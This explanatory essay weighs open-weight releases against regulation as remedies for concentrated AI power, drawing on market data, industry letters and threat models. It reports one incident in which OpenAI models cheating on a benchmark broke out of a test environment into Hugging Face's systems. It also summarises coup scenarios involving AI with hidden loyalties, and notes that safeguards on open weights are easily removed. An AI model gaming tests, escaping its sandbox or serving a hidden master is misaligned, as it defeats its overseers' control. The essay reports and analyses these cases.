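# Open weights or regulation: two remedies for the concentration of AI power

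## The shared worry and the two remedies

Concentration of power in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a few firms, governments or people can use advanced AI to impose their will and others cannot check them. Many people who build AI, invest in it or write about its dangers say they fear this outcome, but they propose opposite remedies. Openness advocates want developers to publish capable AI models so that anyone can run them. Safety advocates want binding rules on the companies that build the most capable models, and on the computing power those companies depend on, because they expect such models to pose catastrophic risks, including concentrated power. The disagreement goes back to 2015, and in the summer of 2026 it became an open quarrel between some of the world's richest companies.

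### What a downloader has that a customer lacks

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data or full details of how the model was trained. Many people in the dispute call such models "open source". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or grants access to the model over the internet.

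Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. It matters so much because of the scaling laws, the measured pattern that models improve predictably as compute and data increase. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A developer can also produce a good model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes far less compute than training from scratch.

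A small law office might use AI to summarise clients' letters. If it pays for a closed model, the letters go to the developer's servers, and the developer decides how long to keep them, which requests to block and when to retire the version the office is used to. If the office downloads an open-weight model onto its own machine, the letters stay there. The office can retrain the model on its old files, and the model will run the same way next year even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind.

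Paying customers learned about that last difference in June 2026. The letter *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts that Anthropic had made 30-day retention of customers' data mandatory on its Claude Fable 5 model. Shortly afterwards, the US Commerce Department used its export powers to require a licence before any foreign national could use the model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching Fable 5 off worldwide. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), the company's Fable and Mythos models stayed offline for nearly three weeks. No official could have caused such a shutdown of a model already stored on thousands of private computers. This also worries safety advocates, because nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to help people make weapons.

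### OpenAI's first answer, and its critics

OpenAI started as the openness camp's flagship. In its founding post of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills, "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It promised to share any patents with the world and encourage its researchers to publish, and its backers committed $1 billion. The quoted phrase originally ended "as is possible safely", according to *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a copy of the press release from the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). OpenAI's page no longer includes the word "safely".

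OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained the reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said the choice was between many AIs and a few, and that many was probably good. Altman said everyone would be able to use what OpenAI built, "instead of useable by, say, just Google". Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good, so having many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single, vastly stronger AI if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

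Six days after the founding, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on Slate Star Codex, that Levy's question assumed somebody would be in control of a superhuman AI at all. He imagined a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Because Dr. Amoral has the easier job, the only hope is that the best researchers and ideas stay with Dr. Good. If Dr. Good publishes everything before finishing the tests, Dr. Amoral will download it and run it the same day.

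Alexander called openness a trade-off that depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control, both unknown. If progress is slow and control is easy, openness stops anyone from exploiting sole possession of the technology. If AI goes quickly from below human level to far above it (a "hard takeoff") and control is difficult, openness lets the most careless person set the pace of development. He also thought people overrated the danger of monopoly, since a government would break up any company that grew too strong. This was the weak part of his case, because it assumes a government that is strong enough to do so and does not want the monopoly for itself.

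People inside OpenAI held a similar view to his. In an early email quoted by Willison (2024), the co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built. Sharing all the science was the right strategy for the short and perhaps the medium term, partly because it helped recruitment. On an early public mission page, OpenAI made a similar point more mildly, writing that it expected in the long term to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

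People concerned with AI safety took both sides of the argument. Bill Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander by calling for overwhelming public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that the safety community was divided, and that many in it were "justifiably afraid" of putting the power to create human-level AI and determine its values into few hands.

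In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the control problem (getting AI to do what its designers intend) from the political problem (getting those who wield it to serve the common good). He found that openness helps with the political problem by making it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits, but worsens the control problem by tightening the race between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers run close together, and none can pause without risking being overtaken. Suppose the safety work needs six more months once the rest of the system is complete. A developer with a long lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one in a tight race loses to someone less careful. The more competitors there are, the likelier it is that one of them will skip the work. Bostrom still favoured openness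 about safety methods and developers' goals, but concluded that the value of other kinds of openness depends on complex trade-offs.

Alexander has since revised his reasons. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he explains that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan before they knew how much compute and training would matter. They imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a frontier lab. Instead, he writes, people with an open-weight model can use it but cannot improve it. So the Dr. Amoral story does not fully apply to the weights that companies publish today, though the worry about misuse still does.

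By 2023 people from OpenAI were backing regulation instead. A white paper, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. Jeremy Howard's reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), remains the fullest statement of the case for openness. Howard argues that a powerful model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a device will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore ends up limiting the public to a restricted service, while the company's insiders keep access to the full model. If AI becomes very powerful, that difference in access becomes a difference in power that no society can sustain. Everyone who craves power will then try to get the full model by paying to train one, by bribery or blackmail, or by rising to the top of an organisation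 that has one. Theft is also easy, since a model is only numbers and copies cost nothing. Howard wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI and require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, but not to regulate the development of models.

### July to September 2026

The 2026 dispute started when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered responses that included sanctions on Chinese labs it suspected of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some officials also reportedly wanted to stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models at all.

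Advocates of openness had already begun making their case. On 2 July the researcher and founder Andy Konwinski (2026) complained in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that AI safety discussion dwells on keeping powerful systems from bad actors and neglects who gets to build and decide.

On Friday 24 July a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with coordinating the letter, while Axios credits Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories argue that open weights create competition, and that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They describe a small number of closed models as single points of failure. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they are published,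 and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should avoid "premature restrictions" and give start-ups and researchers more access to compute. They defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow laws against unlawful copying.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the weekend, though both sell mostly closed models. By 2 August Willison counted 235 signatories, among them Amazon, the Linux Foundation and the start-up investor Y Combinator. Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline.

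Financial interests explain much of this. Axios, in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, notes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling access to models only they hold, and both were preparing to go public. OpenAI signed the letter opposing restrictions despite its apparent interest, perhaps out of conviction, or perhaps because signing required little of the company.

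That Monday Nvidia also launched an Open Secure AI Alliance, with more than 25 other members, to promote open models as tools of defence. A recent incident supported its case. Earlier in July, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark had broken out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, the commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models it could run itself. This is a good example of how useful it is to control your own copy of a model in an emergency, but it is only one incident, and an attacker could have run the same open models.

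Anthropic published its answer on 27 July under the name of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is also about concentrated power, but the holder is different: an authoritarian government, most likely China's, that builds stronger AI than the US and uses it for permanent military superiority or for repression of its own people. Whether such a government publishes its weights makes no difference to that danger, he argued, and the worst model might be one trained in secret for its army and secret police. Cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that escape control came second. He asked for three measures:

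- no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling;
- action against industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

He agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. But he disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He was worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to roll out.

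The next day employees of the frontier labs published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison counted 1,324 signatures. Amodei signed it, as did Sutskever, by then at his own company, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which had just signed the open-weights letter.

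On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg published Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He asked whether a few institutions or everyone will hold superintelligence (AI beyond human ability), and argued that safety comes from a balance of power among many people with strong AI. He announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", acknowledging that it had stopped. His policy positions were closer to Amodei's than his rhetoric suggests. He supported export controls on chips, rejected restrictions on foreign open models, and offered the government early access to half-trained models so that it could prepare defences. But he opposed a fixed review process before release, arguing that America could lose its lead through a delay of even a month, and he defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

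The last exchange of the summer began on 14 August, when the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had told him Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker runs the hedge fund Atreides Management, which had signed the July letter. Anthropic's head of communications called the story, which remains hearsay, "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas also denied it and, according to a Chinese account (瓦砾村夫 2026, *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*), added that economic concentration of power was among the company's greatest worries.

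On 15 August Amodei replied on X without mentioning the alleged remark. He wrote that Baker and others were offering a "false choice" between regulation that concentrates AI in a few chosen companies and politicians, and wide distribution. In his view, AI tends to concentrate power whatever governments do, and open weights only shift some of that power to the owners of compute. He argued that well-made rules could restrain the frontier companies and still leave room for open models.

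David Sacks, an investor and co-host of the podcast who had advised the White House on AI, replied that Amodei had not personally denied the remark. He repeated his charge of regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they should restrain, and mocked an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He wrote that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize". Amodei would not accept that account of his view, since he had written three weeks earlier that he wanted no ban on open weights.

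On September 12, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators and asked governments to require the same of every frontier company. Jake Gold (2026) replied the same day in *An open letter to Dario*, proposing a different law that would require any company offering a model to the public to publish its weights.

### Two loose camps

The openness camp includes chip and cloud companies, makers of open models, start-ups that build on other firms' models, and independent researchers such as Howard. OpenAI and Google are also signatories, although they keep most of their own weights private. The signatories share an opposition to restrictions, but signing does not commit them to publishing anything.

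The safety camp is looser still. Alexander describes it as a mix of safety advocates, effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), rationalists and pause activists who worry about extinction from superintelligence. He writes that most AI safety organisations "have remained quietly neutral" on open weights, though outsiders suspect the camp of wanting a ban. He knows of no organisation that makes a ban the centre of its work, but a few have proposed policies that would rule out open-weight models as a side effect. Alexander is neutral himself. He doubts that open weights can last, but he thinks they may determine whether people enter the age of advanced AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", and that their defenders deserve a chance to try.

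Anthropic is the safety camp's most prominent company, and nothing in its July reply contradicts the denial, but the denial covers less than it seems to. Alexander calls the company's position ambiguous because it praises only open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", and the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. If a mandatory test held back every such model, the best open-weight models would never be released, even without a vote to ban them.

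Some critics belong to neither camp. Tim Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, thinks the industry's rival letters point toward the same future. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would consider public ownership. They recall that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic started them because they feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI, and they argue that the market then turned both labs into that kind of company.

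In the same week of August, Sacks and Amodei both warned about a handful of people having too much power over everyone else. Sacks's remedy is to spread AI models as widely as possible, and Amodei's is to regulate the companies that make them.

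## How advanced AI concentrates power

Sacks and Amodei both assume that AI will concentrate power in a few hands unless somebody acts. This can happen in four ways, and a defence against one may not work against another. A few firms can capture the market for AI. A firm that owns the best model can decide who may use it and for what. A lab or a government can keep its strongest model to itself. Rulers can use AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse their orders.

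### The market

Advanced AI can concentrate power through the market. Because of the scaling laws, a company that buys more compute can expect a better model, which brings in customers and investors whose money pays for a still larger training run. A company that misses a round of training earns less and finds the next round harder to afford. After a few rounds, only a handful of producers remain, and everyone else buys from them.

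Estimates of the cost of entering frontier AI development range from hundreds of millions of dollars to many billions, mostly because people count different things. The smallest figures cover only the final training run, the long computation that produces the finished weights. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for such a run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and expected the largest runs to pass a billion dollars by 2027. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026, when the most expensive run so far had cost hundreds of millions, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

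Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificially generated training data and basic research. This is consistent with Konwinski's claim that a new frontier model costs "into the billions" in total. Compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that presumably includes serving customers as well as research. In late October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy compute.

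Epoch AI's breakdown also points to a limit on this concentration. If exploration takes most of the money, a competitor who learns what worked can skip the failed experiments and reach the same result for a fraction of the cost. The expense therefore makes it much harder to take the lead than to follow closely, which helps explain why a handful of companies lead while many others make good models.

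#### Measuring the concentration

Economists and competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20², or 2,000. Squaring gives large firms much more weight, so one firm with 40 percent adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 percent each add 400 in total. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US merger guidelines, classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

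In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held 88 percent of the market for model access that American businesses buy through an API, the connection a customer's software uses to send requests to a model. The index, which sums the squares of companies' market shares, must therefore be at least about 2,580. That minimum assumes the three companies had equal shares of 29.3 percent each (3 × 29.3²), since any other split of the 88 percent would give a higher sum.

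The 88 percent comes from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, a market report for the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures. They asked 495 American decision-makers how much of their AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by business size, and compared the results with published accounts. The separate shares they report, 40, 27 and 21 percent, raise the floor to 2,770. The other 12 percent went to many small providers and adds little to it.

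Menlo has a large stake in Anthropic, the company at the top of its ranking. It led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and joined a later one worth $3.5 billion (Dataconomy, 2025). The firm's next report, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), gives Anthropic an even larger lead. It appeared on 3 November under a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock-market listing "from your partners". The table shows the shares in Menlo's reports and the lowest index possible given those shares.

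| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Index, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | 2,693 |
| 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 2,770 |
| 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 4,067 |

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 technology chiefs at very large companies and found that OpenAI received 56 percent of their spending on models, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. At about the same time, Menlo, which has the opposite interest, put a different company first and OpenAI's share at less than half that. I would not trust either firm on who is ahead, but both sets of figures show a concentrated market. In Andreessen Horowitz's survey, OpenAI's share alone adds 3,136 points (56 squared) to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

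The ranking of suppliers also depends on the measure. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) counted users instead of dollars and put Google first, with 68 percent of businesses using Google Cloud or its Gemini models against 41 percent for OpenAI. These figures cannot go into the index because businesses use several suppliers, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

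Open-weight models also look much smaller in dollars than in use. In Menlo's latest survey they handled 19 percent of tokens, the word fragments by which developers bill, but earned 4 percent of the money. Price accounts for nearly all of the difference. According to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese news account of the survey, a million tokens cost $0.13 on average from an open model and $0.70 from a closed one. If the three big labs all charged the closed average, they would handle roughly 46, 26 and 8 percent of the tokens, and the index would be around 2,900. That is well below 4,067 and still far above the official line. (Spending on open models is concentrated as well, with 61 percent going to Kimi.)

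A high index is not illegal. The guidelines apply to mergers, and a firm may grow to any size by winning customers. They would matter if a leading firm started buying its rivals. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, and authorities presume harm when the increase is more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. If they accepted Menlo's figures, buying a competitor with even 1 percent of the market would trigger that presumption for Anthropic, since 2 × 55 × 1 is 110.

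There is also decent evidence that competition still works. OpenAI's market share fell from half to barely a quarter in two years, and Google gained 14 points and then lost 12. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology, according to an Epoch report that Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief*, and monopolists do not usually let prices fall like that. The leaders can charge for being the best at the moment, and many buyers will pay for it. The frontier labs' share of all business spending on deploying AI rose from 50 to 69 percent in a year. That money makes the labs rich and influential. It does not by itself let them impose their will on anyone, but it pays for research and models that might let them do so.

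### Gatekeeping

A company that keeps its model's weights private can deny anyone access or change the model's behaviour overnight. It can do this without any law or merger because it alone holds something that other people have come to need.

Konwinski's example is a policy that Anthropic adopted in mid-2026. By his account, the policy let the company degrade some of its model's answers, without telling the user, when the user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski thinks the reversal did not address the real fault, which was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make".

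The secrecy made this worse than an ordinary ban. Customers who are refused know it and can complain or go to another supplier, while customers who are secretly given worse answers keep paying and blame their own work. The same happens to people the company suspects by mistake, such as an academic whose experiments look like a competitor's. The secrecy also spoils research on the model itself, because nobody outside the company can tell whether a bad result reflects the model's abilities or restrictions its owner imposed.

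A gatekeeper has more power when its customers have fewer alternatives. A customer blocked by one of thirty comparable suppliers could easily switch, but with only three suppliers, it matters a great deal whether the other two block the same thing. Konwinski worries most about research, since universities have little access to state-of-the-art systems built on their own discoveries, and a scientist who wants to work at the frontier has to join one of a few secretive companies. He contrasts this with the internet, whose designers let anyone build on its protocols without permission. But running an internet protocol costs almost nothing, so permission was the only obstacle, whereas a researcher with permission to train a frontier model would still need billions of dollars.

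Companies can have good reasons to restrict access to advanced models. Konwinski accepts that these models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and preventing that means turning some users away. He objects to a private company making that choice alone. Publishing the weights means nobody decides who can use a model, while regulation lets the state decide or at least limit the company's choice.

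### The internal lead

A lab can use its best model internally before releasing it, or never release it. The most valuable use is AI research, where the model writes code, designs experiments and checks results. This speeds up the development of the next model, which is even better at the same work. People outside the lab see only its products, so the gap between these and its internal models can grow without their noticing.

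Outsiders cannot test a model they have no access to, so the evidence for this lead comes from what the labs plan and spend. Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and reports that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. This is strong evidence about intentions, because a company has to be careful about what it tells investors in a filing. Stewart reports that OpenAI's own spending on AI coding has soared. In July, employees of the labs were asking for ways to pace automated AI research. None of this shows how many months ahead the labs are.

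Even a small lead may grow if progress accelerates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this argument by comparing two groups on the same growth curve, one six months ahead of the other. If both groups' output keeps doubling every twelve months, the leader's output will always be about 1.4 times the follower's, so the lead never becomes overwhelming.

Suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: twelve months, then six, then three. When the leader finishes its second doubling, it is four times its starting size and the follower has just reached twice its own. Four and a half months later, the leader has doubled twice more, to sixteen times its starting size, and the follower has not yet reached four. The follower is still only six months behind, but the leader has gone from twice its size to more than four times its size.

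The paper adds that a leading group could make a temporary lead permanent. For instance, it might file patents on an unprecedented scale or use its influence to shape national and international rules in its own favour.

This argument has two weak points. First, accelerating growth takes computing power as well as clever researchers. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, much of it experiments, and a thousand AI researchers with excellent ideas would still have to wait for the same chips. Second, followers learn from leaders. Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier cheaply, and competitors can distil any model whose answers they can buy. But a lab can prevent distillation by keeping its model private, which removes one of the ways followers catch up.

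An internal lead benefits the people who control the lab, and there may be very few of them. Mowshowitz reads the filing as leaving Anthropic's founders in charge indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario of where this could lead, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system. With no one overseeing them, some of the group start using it to gain power for themselves. The scenario requires only that a company give its leaders access to its own product.

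### Force

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners attempting a coup in the Soviet Union needed troops to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Officers of the elite unit they had picked refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which police and soldiers restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, and if the government badly mistreats the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. AI weakens both restraints, because an AI system has no family among the people it is used against and refuses only what its developers trained it to refuse. AI also makes protest less effective, because a government that can watch everyone closely may be able to predict a protest and stop it before it grows large enough to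 matter.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use sufficiently advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. It is the most detailed account of how this might happen.

- **AI loyal to one leader.** A head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that answer to that person instead of the law or the institution. This can happen in plain view, perhaps as a sensible-looking modernisation of the army. Once enough of the force consists of machines, the leader no longer needs to persuade anyone to join a coup.
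- **Hidden loyalties.** Somebody who helps build an AI system trains it to serve them in secret. The system behaves normally and passes its security tests. A government then buys it, for instance to control military robots, and when the moment comes it acts for its hidden master. If AI systems help build their successors, a hidden loyalty could also pass from one generation to the next.
- **Exclusive access to capabilities.** A few people in a lab or government have the use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They use it to build up their position until they are strong enough to take over. No robot army is necessary at the start.

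Different people could use each of these methods. Loyalty to one leader mainly helps someone who already holds office, while hidden loyalties help whoever builds or tampers with the system, including a junior engineer or a foreign spy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that outsiders could capture an automated army through hacking or political subversion. Exclusive access results directly from the internal lead, and it gives the head of an AI company a path to political power that the head of a car company has never had.

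Davidson and colleagues propose a different defence for each danger. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, and labs should have outsiders check their systems for hidden loyalties. Labs should also share their strongest capabilities with several parties so that no small group has exclusive access. Finally, governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, which is possible only if the market has several good ones.

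Nobody has yet staged a coup by replacing soldiers and officials with AI, so the argument relies on reasoning about what stopped earlier coups. It also assumes that AI will be capable enough to do these jobs and obedient enough for a usurper to trust. A usurper whose AI had goals of its own would lose control of the country to it, but work on making AI do what its operators want removes this obstacle. Progress on Bostrom's control problem therefore makes his political problem more important, because more depends on who controls the AI and on whether it will refuse an illegal order from its own commander.

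### Which routes each camp watches

Openness advocates mostly worry about the market and gatekeeping. The July letter from Microsoft and others is about competition and single points of failure, and Konwinski's essay is about permission. Howard goes further than most, since his warning about insiders with the full model is about the internal lead. Openness advocates say less about force, although a police state can download an open model as easily as a law office can and run it on far more machines.

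In July, Amodei ranked an authoritarian government with stronger AI than its rivals as the top danger. Such a government would not need a coup because it already commands the police and the army, and AI would free it from worrying about whether they will obey. This is a serious argument, and open weights would not remove the danger. But keeping chips from China does not protect against a president or a lab chief at home, both of whom Davidson and colleagues worry about. Amodei's measures also do not address the market, where his own company is the leader by its investor's count.

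Both camps have trouble addressing the lead a lab holds in unreleased models, even though that lead may matter most if AI research speeds up. A lab could satisfy both Amodei's pre-release tests and Gold's law on publishing weights by not releasing its best model. Amodei's September promise to put outside evaluators inside the company comes closer to solving this problem, because they can see models that no customer has used.

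## What releasing weights spreads, and what stays with the owners of compute

Publishing a model's weights can weaken a firm's hold on the market and its customers, but it does nothing about models that labs keep to themselves. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how publication can weaken that hold, because it happened in stages.

### One release, step by step

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, began selling access to K3 through its website and API on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Until then, it controlled K3 the way a closed lab controls its models. Within days, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

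Once the weights of Kimi K3 appeared on Hugging Face, anyone could download them. Few people own a machine that can run a model this large, so most customers use it through a host, a company that loads the weights onto its own chips and sells access. On the day of the release, Willison (2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) counted seven hosts offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models.

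If one host turns a customer away, the customer can get the same model from another, and no single host can retire the model or make it worse for everybody. Seven hosts selling access to identical weights can compete only on price, speed and terms, so the price should fall towards the cost of the chips and electricity.

That did not happen with K3. Most of the seven charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Moonshot. The licence is probably why. A company that sells access to models must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. The licence for the earlier K2 only required large products to display the model's name. In August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they would earn from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China's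 Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which cites Reuters. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to build competing AI systems with them. Moonshot thus kept much of its control over who may sell K3, though not over who may run it privately.

Even so, open-weight models are usually much cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. Two earlier studies put the difference at 70 to 90 percent. One of them also found that open models' share of one marketplace varies with their relative price and quality, which suggests that buyers treat open and closed models as substitutes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared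 with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Prices have also fallen. Mozilla, a committed advocate of openness, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the lowest price for a model at GPT-4's level fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Better chips and more efficient software would have cut prices even without open weights, so releases can't explain the whole fall. The fall may not continue. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first such increase for an open model.

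People who download the weights can also change them. They can retrain the model on their own documents, or store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Many groups now do this for others. The LM Studio community, which repackages other people's models for ordinary computers, was the most downloaded publisher of new models on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, ahead of every lab. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can also often easily remove a model's safeguards by reversing the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

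Finally, a release is permanent. Moonshot can write a stricter licence for its next model, but nobody can switch off K3 the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June. Foreign governments have noticed the difference, and Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* asks why any of them would let a single American company or government control their relationship to such a powerful technology.

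### How far behind the free models are

The value of an open-weight alternative depends on how well it performs. Researchers measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months, by finding how much earlier a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score.

Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the index, which is also the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Stewart reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months. These scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, but Epoch AI's margins of error overlap, running from 148 to 159 for Kimi and from 151 to 161 for Gemini.

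Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used data from METR, which measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so a closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as its best open rival could (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74).

A lag of the same number of months puts an open model further behind when progress is faster. If task length doubled every three months, a closed model 4.4 months ahead could handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the open model's. Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that "the months are denser now" even though the lag is fewer months than before. He puts K3 at least four months behind and probably six.

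Mozilla also finds that open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. Open models are improving this quickly partly because their developers copy what closed models can already do, and they cannot copy a model that does not exist yet. It is therefore not sensible to forecast by extending the two trends, which would have open models overtake closed ones in about eleven months.

The gap is probably larger for hacking ability. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short tasks such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI also had models attack simulated networks from beginning to end without help. One of these networks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take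 a human expert around 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and says its setup probably understates the open models' ability slightly.

The estimate leaves out some of the biggest advances in hacking ability that AISI has recorded, which came in April from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI does not claim that open models will repeat them on the same schedule. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes two later measurements of the lag, both longer than the average lag for general ability.

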